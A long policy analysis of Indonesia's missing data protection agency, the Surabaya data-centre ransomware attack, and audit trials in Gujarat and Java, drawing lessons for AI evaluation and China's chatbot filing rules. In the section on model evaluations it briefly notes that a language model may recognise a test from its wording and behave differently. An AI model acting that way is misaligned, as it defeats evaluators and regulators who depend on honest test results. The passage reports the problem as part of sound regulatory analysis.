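Indonesia, with about 280 million people, has had a Personal Data Protection Law in force since October 2022 but has not created its data protection agency, whereas India has a board but no members. Indonesia's law covers public bodies as well as companies. These public bodies include 38 provinces and more than 500 cities and regencies (mostly rural districts with their own governments), which hold health, welfare and population records and manage their own information security.

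### Four years without a regulator

The law took effect on 17 October 2022 with a two-year grace period. *Government moving at snail's pace in forming data protection body* (Loasana, 2024) describes this as the time the government had to set up the agency. *Indonesia's data law faces court test* (PPC Land, 2026) describes it as a transition period for data controllers and the companies that process data for them. The law's transitional article supports PPC Land's reading, since it addresses controllers and processors and sets no date for the government. Companies and local administrations therefore had a legal deadline, but the government did not, although critics expected the agency to be ready by then.

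In April 2026, a year and a half after its data protection law came into full effect, Indonesia still had neither implementing rules nor a data protection agency (Greenleaf and Rahman, *Indonesian Constitutional Cases Challenge PDP Law*, 2026). The rules came three months later. Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026) describes most of the steps towards creating the agency.

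| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2022 | The law takes effect |
| Late 2022 to 2024 | The communications ministry prepares a draft presidential regulation to create the agency |
| 17 October 2024 | The grace period ends |
| 4 March 2025 | The president gives permission to proceed with the draft |
| March to September 2025 | Ministries discuss it |
| October 2025 | The Ministry of Law starts checking it against other laws |
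| 20 May 2026 | The draft goes to the president |
| 16 July 2026 | President Prabowo Subianto signs Government Regulation 33, the rules for applying the law |
| 21 July 2026 | A deputy minister expects the agency regulation in about two months |
| 4 November 2026 | The ministry says the draft is final and with the president |
| 16 January 2027 | The duties in Regulation 33 start to apply |

No presidential signature had been reported by early December 2026, so the agency still did not exist. The draft's route is also somewhat unclear. *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates* (2026), a client note from the law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, reported in March that the draft was already with the State Secretariat, two months before its formal submission to the president. The draft may have gone back for more work.

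*Kebuntuan Pembentukan Lembaga Pelindungan Data Pribadi dan Implikasinya terhadap Efektivitas UU PDP* (2026), a journal article, attributes the deadlock over creating the agency to the lack of a government regulation setting out its structure, working methods and funding. That explanation looks weaker now, because the government issued Regulation 33 in July but did not then set up the agency. PPC Land attributes the delay to a dispute over where the agency should sit in the government.

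The draft settles that dispute with a compromise. The agency would be outside the ministries but would report to the president through the communications ministry. It would have a head, appointed by the president, and three deputies. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners add that the ministry would have no operational control over the agency. However, the state news agency ANTARA (2026) reported that the ministry's secretary general had promised parliament in February that the agency would report directly to the president.

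The reporting line matters because the agency will have to judge public bodies, including the ministry itself. At first the agency would also borrow the staff of the ministry's existing data protection unit, who would later transfer to it. That is a sensible start, since Brazil's agency also began with borrowed officials. But if its staff, habits and reporting line all come from the ministry, the agency could end up being the existing unit under a new name.

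### Duties that depend on the agency

The text of Regulation 33, which has 225 articles, began circulating only in late August, about six weeks into the six-month transition, and the State Secretariat's website still did not have it in early September, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *PDP Law Updates* (2026). Danny Kobrata, a lawyer quoted in The Star's *New rules likely to unlock cross-border data flows* (2026), thinks companies now have "no more excuses" for failing to comply. That is true of some duties, but Kurniawan (2026), in *Indonesia sets detailed data protection rules, but enforcement gaps remain*, names transfers abroad and impact assessments among those that still depend on the agency.

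| Part of the regime | What the agency has to do |
|---|---|
| Transfers to countries with adequate protection | Assess the countries and publish a list |
| Transfers under standard contract clauses | Write the clauses |
| Transfers within a corporate group | Approve the group's internal rules beforehand |
| Impact assessments for risky uses of data | Issue the technical rules and advise controllers who ask |
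| Complaints under the law | Receive them and investigate |
| Fines of up to 2 percent of annual revenue | Impose them |

In theory, companies could rely on people's consent to send data abroad in the meantime, but only for one-off transfers that involve few people, and the regulation requires the controller to tell the agency about them.

The lack of an agency has already complicated a trade deal. In February 2026 Indonesia promised the United States that it would recognise American data protection as adequate. Regulation 33 gives that decision to the agency, which would have to assess American law and, if independent, might conclude otherwise.

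Controllers can meet other duties without a regulator. They can keep a record of how they use data, secure their systems, and answer most requests to see or correct data within 72 hours. They can also appoint a data protection officer. A 2025 Constitutional Court ruling extended that duty to controllers that meet any one of the law's conditions, instead of only those that meet all of them. One condition is using personal data to provide public services, so in effect every province, regency and city needs an officer.

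The rule on reporting breaches is likely to work badly for weak local governments. A controller must notify the agency and the people affected within 72 hours, but under Regulation 33 the 72 hours start only when the controller has established the breach with certainty and on reasonable grounds. Rajah & Tann Asia welcomes this because companies need time to investigate, and suggests that system logs and forensic reports could provide the proof. A regency that keeps no logs may never reach certainty, in which case the 72 hours never start. The rule is reasonable for a bank with a security team, but it gives a badly run local government a reason to avoid investigating thoroughly.

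It is also unclear how the fines would work for local governments. The regulation's explanatory notes define revenue as gross economic inflows, a definition that suits companies. Most regencies depend largely on transfers from Jakarta, so here too a fine would mostly move public money between budgets.

### The ministry, the police and the courts

Until the agency opens, a directorate general of the communications ministry oversees the law under a 2025 regulation on the ministry's organisation (Chambers, *Doing Business In... 2026*, 2026). Most of the directorate's powers come from older rules on electronic systems. The ministry can trace reported breaches, demand information from the operators of electronic systems and take administrative action against them (Chambers, *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, 2026). The financial regulator supervises banks and insurers. The national cyber agency,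 BSSN, handles the technical side of serious incidents, and operators of vital infrastructure must report to it within 24 hours.

The ministry checks registered operators' apps and websites against the law, monitors daily for illegal sales of personal data and takes reports from the public, ANTARA reported from a parliamentary hearing. These checks can reveal a missing privacy notice but are much less likely to reveal an unpatched server in a regency hospital. The ministry has also prepared a task force to oversee incidents during the handover to the agency.

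Police and prosecutors can act against people who steal or misuse data, because the law's criminal provisions do not depend on the agency. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners used court registers and government directories to count at least 23 criminal cases, 7 civil cases and 6 constitutional decisions involving the law by 11 March 2026. The registers may be incomplete, but 36 cases in almost three and a half years is very few for a country of this size. Police had handled more than 32,000 reports of cybercrime by January 2025, 14,495 of them about online fraud, according to Lembaga Administrasi Negara, the state's institute of public administration. Many of those reports would not involve a violation of the data protection law, so the comparison shows only that the law plays a small part in policing.

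The law firm describes three criminal convictions from 2025. One defendant had used other people's identities to open Telegram accounts and sell one-time passwords, another had misused personal data to reactivate a dormant account, and a third had broken into government systems and sold employees' data on the dark web. The court in the Telegram case relied mainly on the data protection law. In the other two cases, the main basis was the older law on electronic transactions, and the data protection law was an alternative.

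In the case of the government systems, the court punished the intruder, but a criminal trial of an intruder does not examine why the system was open to attack or order the office running it to make repairs. A regulator would normally do both, and could do so before anyone stole anything.

Civil courts can order compensation, but a claimant has to know who mishandled the data and pay for a lawsuit. In January 2026, three former contract workers sued in West Jakarta, alleging that their employer had run credit checks on them without their consent. The suit also covered lost pay and the end of their contracts. Someone whose only grievance is a leaked address would rarely find a lawsuit worthwhile.

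Five citizens, all bank customers and users of digital services, have asked the Constitutional Court to hold that the law's article on the agency is constitutional only if the government actually sets up the agency. Mahkamah Konstitusi's *Urgensi Pembentukan Lembaga Pelindungan Data Pribadi Diuji ke MK* (2026), the court's own notice, reports that they argued at a hearing on 25 June 2026 that the agency's absence leaves people without effective protection. One said that someone had misused a family member's account data. A ruling in their favour would not give the agency a budget or staff.

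### Regional offices and their scores

Indonesia decentralised much of its government after President Suharto fell in 1998. Under the 2014 law on regional government, the central government shares responsibility for communications and information security with provinces, regencies and cities. Each regional government has an office for communications and informatics, which typically runs its websites, networks and applications, and often its information security and statistics. In small regions, this office may also handle other subjects.

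The communications ministry and BSSN set standards for these offices, but the regional budget funds the offices and the governor, regent or mayor appoints their heads. A regent who has to choose between hiring a security engineer and a midwife will often choose the midwife, and most voters would probably agree. The ministry can send a circular about backups but cannot move money within the regency's budget.

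The ministry for administrative reform has scored the digital administration of central and regional bodies on a scale from 1 to 5. The national average was 2.79 in 2023. Sumedang, a regency in West Java, has been among the best-rated, and the ministry promoted its applications as a model for other regions. It is close to Bandung, a large university city with many programmers. Several regencies in the Papuan highlands have been in the lowest band, below 1.8. Many villages there can be reached only by small plane or on foot, and electricity and internet connections are unreliable. The data protection law gives Sumedang and the highland regencies the same duties.

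The score is a poor guide to the safety of their data, though. Under the 2020 evaluation rules, it combines 47 indicators, and digital services count for 45.5 percent of the total. Only three indicators, with about 4.3 percent of the weight between them, deal directly with information security. They cover whether the body has a security policy, manages security and audits it. A region with the lowest mark on all three and the top mark on everything else would still score about 4.8 out of 5.

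Papua's low scores are still informative, because an office that can barely run a website is unlikely to detect an intruder. High scores are less informative, so the new agency could inspect a random sample of regencies, much as central auditors did in a well-known trial of village road projects.

### The attack on the temporary national data centre

The central government had a plausible plan to compensate for weak local offices by moving their systems into a national data centre. The communications ministry had counted about 2,700 government data centres and server rooms, and said that only about 3 percent met international standards. While it built a permanent national centre, ministries and regional governments used temporary ones, including one in Surabaya, Indonesia's second-largest city.

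On 17 June 2024 someone began trying to disable Windows Defender, the security software on the Surabaya servers. BSSN later said the destructive phase began in the early hours of 20 June, when the attackers installed malicious files, deleted important parts of the file system and shut down running services. Windows Defender crashed within about a minute. The attackers used a new version of ransomware called Brain Cipher, which encrypts files so that their owners cannot read them, and demanded $8 million for the key, which the government refused to pay.

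More than two days passed between the first sign of trouble and the encryption. A team watching the servers around the clock should have noticed someone disabling their protection. A stronger local office might also have missed it, but the reason for moving data to a national centre was that it would be better at detecting such attacks.

Airport passengers noticed first, when immigration systems failed and long queues formed. BSSN told parliament that 282 public bodies used the centre and that the attack had hit 239 of them. The 239 consisted of about 30 ministries and other central bodies, 15 provinces, and almost 200 regencies and cities. The other 43 had kept only backups there, so their main systems continued to run.

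Hinsa Siburian, then head of BSSN, said that 98 percent of the data in the Surabaya centre had no backup. Budi Arie Setiadi, the communications minister at the time, said that the centre offered backups but let each agency decide whether to use them, and that agencies had not done so because of tight budgets. Meutya Hafid, who chaired the parliamentary commission that questioned both officials and is now communications minister, called the lack of backups stupidity.

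The immigration service recovered within days because it had a copy of its own data and could move its systems to Amazon's cloud. Regencies without a copy had to wait for the central government. In early July the ministry's director general for informatics resigned, and the attackers apologized and published a decryption key free of charge. Indonesia was lucky that they did, because its recovery depended on the key.

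The attack does not prove that local servers would have been safer. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 regencies each run their own server, with a 5 percent chance of losing all its data in a given year. On average, ten regencies would lose their data each year. Moving them all to a shared centre with a 1 percent annual risk would cut that average to two, but all 200 would lose their data at the same time, about once a century.

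Even with a lower average loss, losing everything at once is worse than losing the same amount in small pieces. A regency whose server fails alone can get help from its neighbours, the province and BSSN's specialists, but if 200 servers fail on the same morning, every office needs the same few specialists. The shared centre's risk may also rise above 1 percent, because an attacker has more reason to spend weeks on a target that holds data from hundreds of public bodies.

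A shared data centre can keep most of its benefits if someone makes separate backups that an intruder in the main system cannot reach. In Surabaya, the ministry and the agencies could each assume that this was the other's job, because the ministry had offered backups and the agencies had handed their systems to the ministry. A small regency had to pay for the extra storage but could hardly judge the risk. After the attack, the minister promised to make backups compulsory, but including them in the basic service from the start would have been cheaper.

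The data protection law does not make it much easier to divide responsibility. It generally places the main liability on the data controller, which would be the regency, and makes a processor separately liable if it breaks the law or ignores the controller's instructions. The regency, though the weaker party, is therefore the first to answer for data it keeps in a system it cannot inspect. The agency that should decide how to divide liability would report through the ministry that ran the centre.

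Indonesia is meanwhile connecting more of its public data. Khalisha (2026) reports in *Government targets two-month deadline for integrated data rules* that parliament passed a law on "One Data Indonesia" on 6 October 2026, and that the government gave itself two months to write the rules for integrating data from many institutions. Rahayu (2026), in *Indonesia has a new data law. Now comes the hard part*, expects the main difficulty to be getting very different government institutions to apply national standards in their daily work. Institutions can share standards without sharing servers, and the rules would be a good place to require separate backups and specify who pays for them.

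### Presidential regulations on AI

Indonesia has no general AI law. The communications ministry issued a circular on AI ethics in 2023, and the financial regulator has its own code for financial technology companies. CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026) reported in July that the government was preparing a national AI roadmap and new ethics rules. Liputan6's *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (2026) reported that they were still in preparation on 20 October.

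The government has drafted the roadmap as a presidential regulation, alongside the one on the data protection agency. In July the deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, said the roadmap would sort AI products into low, medium and high risk, with more rules for the riskier ones. He also said it was meant to support innovation, "not to restrict it". PPC Land noted that the ministry's announcement did not explain which products belong in which group, what their developers must do or who decides.

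Parliament may want something stronger. According to CNN Indonesia's *Komisi I Usul RUU AI Masuk Prolegnas di DPR* (2026), its commission for communications and defence proposed in November adding an AI bill to the 2027 legislative programme, though a place on the programme does not guarantee that the bill will become law.

Patria's outline gives provinces, regencies and cities no part in supervising AI developers, which is probably wise given the state of many regional offices. But they will use AI, and the data protection rules already apply to them as users. The explanatory notes to Regulation 33 list AI and machine learning among the new technologies that require an impact assessment. From January 2027, a regency that wants software to help choose who receives welfare payments will have to describe how it uses the data, assess the risks to the people concerned and propose ways to reduce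 them. It may well have to do this before there is an agency to write the technical rules or answer its questions.

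## Local safety inspectors outside data protection: trials and failures

Most of the evidence on data protection agencies comes from surveys, budgets and case counts. It shows that many local bodies fall short, but it is a poor guide to what would help, because the bodies that adopt a remedy may already be better run. Testing a remedy means trying it in some local bodies and comparing them with similar ones that go without it.

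Researchers have run randomised trials in pollution control and public works, where central governments also set the rules or provide the money and local bodies do most of the work. A lottery decides who gets the new treatment, so the two groups start out alike on average, and a clear difference at the end probably results from the treatment.

### Auditors who worked for the factories they audited

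Three of the trials took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. National laws limit factory pollution, but state boards do nearly all the enforcement, and Gujarat's board is responsible for about 20,000 plants.

In 1996 the state's High Court concluded that inspections were failing and required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Under the court's safeguards, auditors need technical qualifications, may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while the visits and laboratory tests for a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

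Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire a private auditor. For about half of them, four things changed:

- A lottery chose the auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
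- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also took readings at plants that had stayed under the old system. Auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants above the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. The auditors had reported 73 percent of the plants just below the limit, compared with 19 percent in the engineers' readings.

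Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new arrangement made such false readings about 80 percent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants where a lottery had chosen them, so they were already able to do a proper audit under the old system.

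The treated factories also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the estimate comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

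The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because mainly the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Moderate polluters had less reason to do so, since they had little to fear from an honest report. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10 percent of cases, compared with more than 70 percent when a reading was over ten times the limit.

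Because the four changes were introduced together, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers tentatively estimate that the whole scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. The board added the lottery, the fixed fees and the rechecks to its guidelines in January 2015, according to *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, a summary by the IGC, the research centre that helped pay for the study.

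### More inspections

A regulator that enforces too little could also send its own inspectors out more often. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this in Gujarat during the same years, with a sample of 960 plants. The board doubled the inspection rate for the treated plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and average emissions did not fall measurably.

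The extra visits were poorly targeted because they were assigned at random. Inspectors who chose for themselves went mostly to the plants they expected to be dirtiest, visiting some as often as ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit a year. The random visits therefore found fewer extreme violators. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the board chooses itself reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate is less certain than the trial's direct findings because it comes from a model of how the board picks its targets, fitted to the trial's results.

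This is some of the best evidence that local officials know things the centre does not. A central rule requiring the same number of visits to every plant would have wasted much of that knowledge. But inspectors who are free to choose can also avoid a friend's factory, and if they visit only the plants they suspect, they will miss dangerous ones that look harmless. A sensible regulator would probably leave most visits to its inspectors' judgement and choose a small share at random as a check on them.

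### Continuous monitoring in Surat

Inspectors see a factory on only a few days a year. In Surat, a city of seven million, the board ordered 318 large plants that burn coal and other solid fuels to install monitors that continuously measure the particles in their chimneys. An earlier randomised trial had found that the monitors alone did not reduce pollution. The law allowed penalties only on the basis of samples taken in person, so the board could not punish a violation using the monitor's readings alone.

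Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when the readings had consequences in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*. A lottery put 162 of the plants into a new emissions market, and the other 156 stayed under the old rules. The board capped the market group's total emissions and issued permits that each covered one kilogram of particles. It gave away 80 percent of the permits and auctioned the rest. Plants that could clean up cheaply sold their spare permits to plants with higher cleanup costs.

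Each plant also had to leave a deposit with the board, 200,000 rupees in most cases. A plant without enough permits lost 200 rupees of its deposit for every kilogram it had not covered, while the average bid for a permit in the first trading period was about 13 rupees. The board fined a couple of plants early on, and after that nearly all of them complied.

Between September 2019 and April 2021, with a long break for the pandemic, plants in the market held enough permits 99 percent of the time. They emitted 20 to 30 percent less than the other plants. Greenstone and colleagues also estimate that the market made it 11 percent cheaper to reach a given level of emissions.

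Readings often went missing at first, and factories blamed their internet connections. The board then began filling the gaps with high values, so factories lost money when their monitors sent no readings. "Suddenly, everyone's monitors started working," Greenstone told Think Global Health, an online magazine. Under Indonesia's breach rule, by contrast, an office benefits from keeping no logs.

The air also got cleaner because the cap turned out to be stricter than the old rules, and the board then lowered it from 280 to 170 tons a month when it saw how cheap the permits were. The researchers helped write the market's rules and sat on the committee that oversaw it. They had first proposed emissions markets to India's state regulators in 2010, nine years before trading began. Few local agencies have a team of economists helping them for that long. Gujarat is nevertheless setting up a second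 market in Ahmedabad, and the neighbouring state of Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

The Gujarat trials suggest that a regulator should treat discretion over where to inspect differently from discretion over whom to punish. Inspectors chose where to inspect fairly well, but the board left most violators alone when it could decide whom to punish. Compliance was much better once a formula set the fine.

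### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) describes an older trial involving Indonesia's central auditors. In 2003 and 2004, 608 villages on Java were each about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's annual budget. An elected local team bought the materials and hired the workers. A village normally had a 4 percent chance of a visit from the central government's audit agency. Before construction began, officials told 283 of the villages that an audit was certain.

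Olken's engineers estimated how much money had disappeared by digging samples out of the finished roads, pricing the materials with local suppliers and asking villagers what they had earned. They also built test roads to learn how much sand and gravel is lost without any theft. On average, 24 percent of reported spending was unaccounted for. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share from roughly 28 percent to 20 percent.

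A fifth of the money was missing even when auditors were certain to come. Village officials also gave more of the jobs to relatives when they expected an audit, which may have been a substitute for stealing. Most of the auditors' findings concerned procedure and would not have proved theft in court. Brazil's audit courts have a similar weakness when they check data protection.

Olken also tested supervision by villagers. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. In others, villagers received anonymous comment forms along with the invitations. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but the average effect on missing money was small and could have been due to chance.

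The invitations reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, which account for three-quarters of the cost. A worker knows whether he was paid, but cannot easily tell whether a road contains as much gravel as the receipts show, and has little reason to find out for everyone else's benefit. Data protection authorities that rely on complaints have the same problem. The comment forms did help where schools distributed them without the village government's involvement.

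Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the same trial in *Monitoring Corruption*, with results more favourable to the villagers. They found that the invitations and forms had a large effect in villages that expected no audit and no effect in villages that expected one. Villagers may leave the work to auditors if they know an audit is coming. Subgroup findings are more likely to be flukes than a trial's main result, but if this one is right, local complaints are most useful where central inspectors never go.

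### Random audits of Brazilian municipalities

Brazil's federal government has used a lottery to choose municipalities for audits of how they use federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that the lottery had picked before with those it was picking for the first time. The study covers 1,949 municipalities between 2006 and 2013, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and made legal action 20 percent more likely.

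The effect in Brazil is much smaller than in Java, although both studies report a figure of eight. Olken's eight percentage points are a fall of more than a quarter in the missing money. Knowing that an audit is coming seems to deter people more than having been through one. The Javanese officials knew they would be audited, while a Brazilian mayor who had already been audited could only guess at the chance of another.

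The audits also seem to affect politicians more than their staff. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that the audits did little to reduce corruption among municipal civil servants. The only short-run improvement was in management practices, and it lasted four years and appeared only in very corrupt municipalities. Civil servants do much of the work in data protection and safety inspection, so threatening the mayor's career may not be enough to improve it.

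No one seriously disputes the quality of the auditors. The government recruits them on merit and sends them for only two weeks, so a mayor has little time to win them over. The lottery also protects them from accusations of targeting the president's opponents. A central regulator that has to judge states or towns run by other parties, as India's data protection board will, could use a lottery for the same protection.

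### The Coldrif deaths

Trials like these need outcomes that are common enough to count, such as pollution readings or missing gravel, so they cannot show whether inspectors prevent rare disasters. The only evidence on that question comes from case histories.

In the autumn of 2025, more than 20 young children in India died of kidney failure after taking a cough syrup called Coldrif, most of them in the state of Madhya Pradesh. The syrup was about 48 percent diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent. The legal limit is 0.1 percent, so any competent laboratory would have caught it with one test. The manufacturer, Sresan Pharmaceuticals, had its factory in another state, Tamil Nadu.

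Indian law divides the supervision of medicines much as it divides the supervision of pollution. The central government writes the standards, and the states license and inspect factories. The central regulator, CDSCO, coordinates the states and has a larger role in exports.

The manufacturer should have made the first check, since companies must have their own testing facilities and qualified staff and must test their raw materials. At the Sresan factory, investigators found containers of the solvent without bills, according to Free Press Journal's *CAG report reveals Tamil Nadu drug testing lapses as 23 children die*. A company that buys ingredients without recording the purchase is unlikely to report its own failed tests, so safety depended on outside inspectors.

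State inspectors were supposed to visit Sresan at least once a year. South First's *TNHDA flags regulatory gaps in drug monitoring after toxic cough syrup tragedy* (2026) summarises a report by a Tamil Nadu health association, which concluded that the state had not carried out the yearly inspections for at least 14 years, roughly the whole time since Sresan got its licence in 2011. The association campaigns for stronger regulation, but its claim is easy to believe because leaking equipment and missing safeguards on the scale found after the deaths take time to develop. Inspectors recorded 39 critical and 325 major violations, according to South First's *Leaking equipment and non-pharma materials* (2025).

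The central government issued stricter manufacturing standards in December 2023, but these did not help either. The factory did not meet them, and some did not apply to companies below a certain turnover. Small firms have the most trouble paying for better equipment, but their factories can poison as many children as those of large firms.

Manufacturers have to enter their products on a national portal, and in 2023 CDSCO began to build a central database and sent reminders to companies and state regulators. Sresan never registered. CDSCO officials blame Tamil Nadu for not sharing information about the company, according to Outlook India's *CDSCO Investigation Exposes Regulatory Lapses In Coldrif Cough Syrup Case*. CDSCO might have noticed Sresan's absence itself, but reminders were not enough for that. It would have had to obtain the state's list of licences and compare it with its own list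 of registered companies.

Testing medicines already on sale was the last chance to catch the contamination. Patel (2025) reports in *Inside Coldrif Scandal* that Sresan made the contaminated batch in May 2025 and that it was on the market for months before anyone flagged it. India's national auditor had found lapses in Tamil Nadu's drug testing. Madhya Pradesh, where children were taking the syrup, could also have tested it, but officials there and at CDSCO collected samples only after children had fallen ill.

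When the authorities did act, they acted separately. The table combines dates from Outlook India, RAPS's *WHO raises alert over DEG-contaminated cough syrup* and The Hitavada's *TN Govt completely revokes licence of adulterated cough syrup firm* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September | The World Health Organization notices clusters of illness and deaths |
| 1–2 October | Tamil Nadu inspects the factory at the request of Madhya Pradesh |
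| 3 October | CDSCO inspects it without the state, which it had asked to take part |
| 4 October | CDSCO advises Tamil Nadu to cancel the company's licence |
| 8 October | Police from Madhya Pradesh arrest the owner; India reports the contamination to the WHO |
| 13 October | Tamil Nadu announces that it has cancelled the licence; federal investigators raid the firm and senior state drug officials |

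Most complaints about Tamil Nadu's conduct in these two weeks come from unnamed CDSCO officials, who had an interest in blaming the state. They said that it had inspected the factory without telling them, had been slow to share its test results and had not acted on their advice. The last complaint is at least incomplete, because by 9 October the state had moved to freeze the company's stocks, stop production and start criminal proceedings.

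Tamil Nadu's inspectors found hundreds of violations in only two days. As in the Delhi licence office, the staff could recognise a failure when they looked for one. It is less clear why nobody had looked earlier, and officials declined to explain this to South First. The health association's president blames a shortage of laboratories and staff. The federal raids, part of a money-laundering investigation, raise the possibility of corruption but don't prove it.

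India had several earlier warnings. Indian-made syrups contaminated with the same solvent had killed around 70 children in The Gambia in 2022 and 18 in Uzbekistan, and 12 children had died in Jammu, in northern India, in 2019 and 2020, according to the German broadcaster DW. From June 2023 the central government required laboratory tests of cough syrups before export, but not of those sold in India, which it left to the states.

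Two months after the deaths, a state laboratory found that another of Sresan's syrups did not contain what it should. South First's *Tamil Nadu flags 24 substandard cough syrups including Sresan's* also reports that Tamil Nadu accounted for more than half of the cough syrup failures in CDSCO's report for that month. Like Europe's data protection fines, this figure is ambiguous. The state's factories could be worse than others, or its laboratories could finally have begun to test more.

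### Smokestacks and model evaluations

AI regulators could borrow from all of this, but every success in Gujarat depended on an established way to measure pollution. The law allows 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of chimney gas. Two teams using the same method at the same chimney a few days apart should get similar numbers. If one team repeatedly reports 140 and the other 300, someone is probably cheating.

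The results of many AI model evaluations depend on how the testers run them. Two competent teams testing whether a model can help someone break into a computer network may reach opposite conclusions because they wrote different prompts, gave the model different tools or spent different amounts of time. A negative result may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Even when the teams agree, there is often no legal limit to compare the result with.

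This weakens the rechecks, since a different result the second time does not show that the first evaluator was dishonest. The accuracy bonus could even do harm, because evaluators paid more for matching the recheck would have a reason to run only the standard tests, and the most valuable evaluator may be the one who finds a danger that others have missed.

Surprise visits would also be less useful for AI than for factories. Managers who know the date of an audit can run a factory's filters properly for that day, so the engineers in Gujarat came unannounced. A language model can sometimes detect from the wording of a task that it is a test, and may then behave differently even if the developer didn't know the test was coming.

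AI evaluation and factory emissions auditing have the same conflict of interest. An evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and leniency is harder to detect when there is no agreed measurement to check the report against. That makes independent appointment and payment more important for AI than for factory emissions. But the trial tested these two reforms only together with the rechecks and the bonus, so how well they would work without them is unknown. Duflo and colleagues expected that auditors who got a higher fee without any monitoring would keep the money or pass some of it back to the factory.

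A lottery also needs enough auditors to choose from. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms were working, and any of them could measure a textile plant in a day. Far fewer organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models, and they may need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to get to know a client. These would suit AI better, but they would also give auditors and developers more time to become friends.

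Some of the lessons do not depend on measurement. A regulator can treat missing information as a bad sign, as the board in Surat did with monitors that sent no data, and presume that a model has a dangerous ability if its developer does not hand over the test results. Central and local authorities can compare their lists of the companies they supervise, which might have exposed Sresan years earlier. An inspector can also check whether a developer filed a report on time or kept the records it promised to keep. These checks have clear answers but can reveal little, as when the Javanese auditors found faulty paperwork and missed most of the theft.

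The trials measured averages, which is reasonable for air pollution because every ton less makes the air a little cleaner. With cough syrup, a single bad batch did the damage, so improvements at most factories would have mattered little. The gravest risks of AI are more like the cough syrup case. A reform that made most developers somewhat more careful could look successful in a trial and still fail to stop the one model that causes a catastrophe.

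## China: provincial review of generative AI services

Evaluations of AI models lack the agreed measurements that made pollution audits work in Gujarat. But China has written a national standard for one kind of evaluation, with sample sizes and pass rates, and its provinces help to apply it. A company that wants to offer its own chatbot to the Chinese public first applies to the cyberspace office of its province. That office reviews the application, and the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), decides.

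By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed this procedure, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A central government can therefore implement an AI safety requirement through provincial offices, at least where safety mainly means keeping forbidden content out of a chatbot's answers.

### The measures and the standard

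The legal basis for the review is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven national authorities jointly issued these binding measures, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). They apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model and use it internally without review.

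Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", roughly the power to sway opinion or get people to act together. The rules do not define either term. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that in practice the duty covers all public-facing AI services, including foreign ones. Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot, an early case, opened to the general public in September 2023 after the government approved its filing (*Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example*, 2024).

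Filing sounds like a formality, but Pi and colleagues classify it as approval before launch. A company that skips it risks a forced takedown, a fine and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible. (A separate register of algorithms, which companies fill in entirely online, had 5,822 entries in November 2025.)

The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* lists the standard as recommended rather than mandatory, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark that companies have to meet. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. Their involvement probably made the tests more practical, but they also had a reason to keep the tests easy, since their own services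 have to pass them.

### One application, step by step

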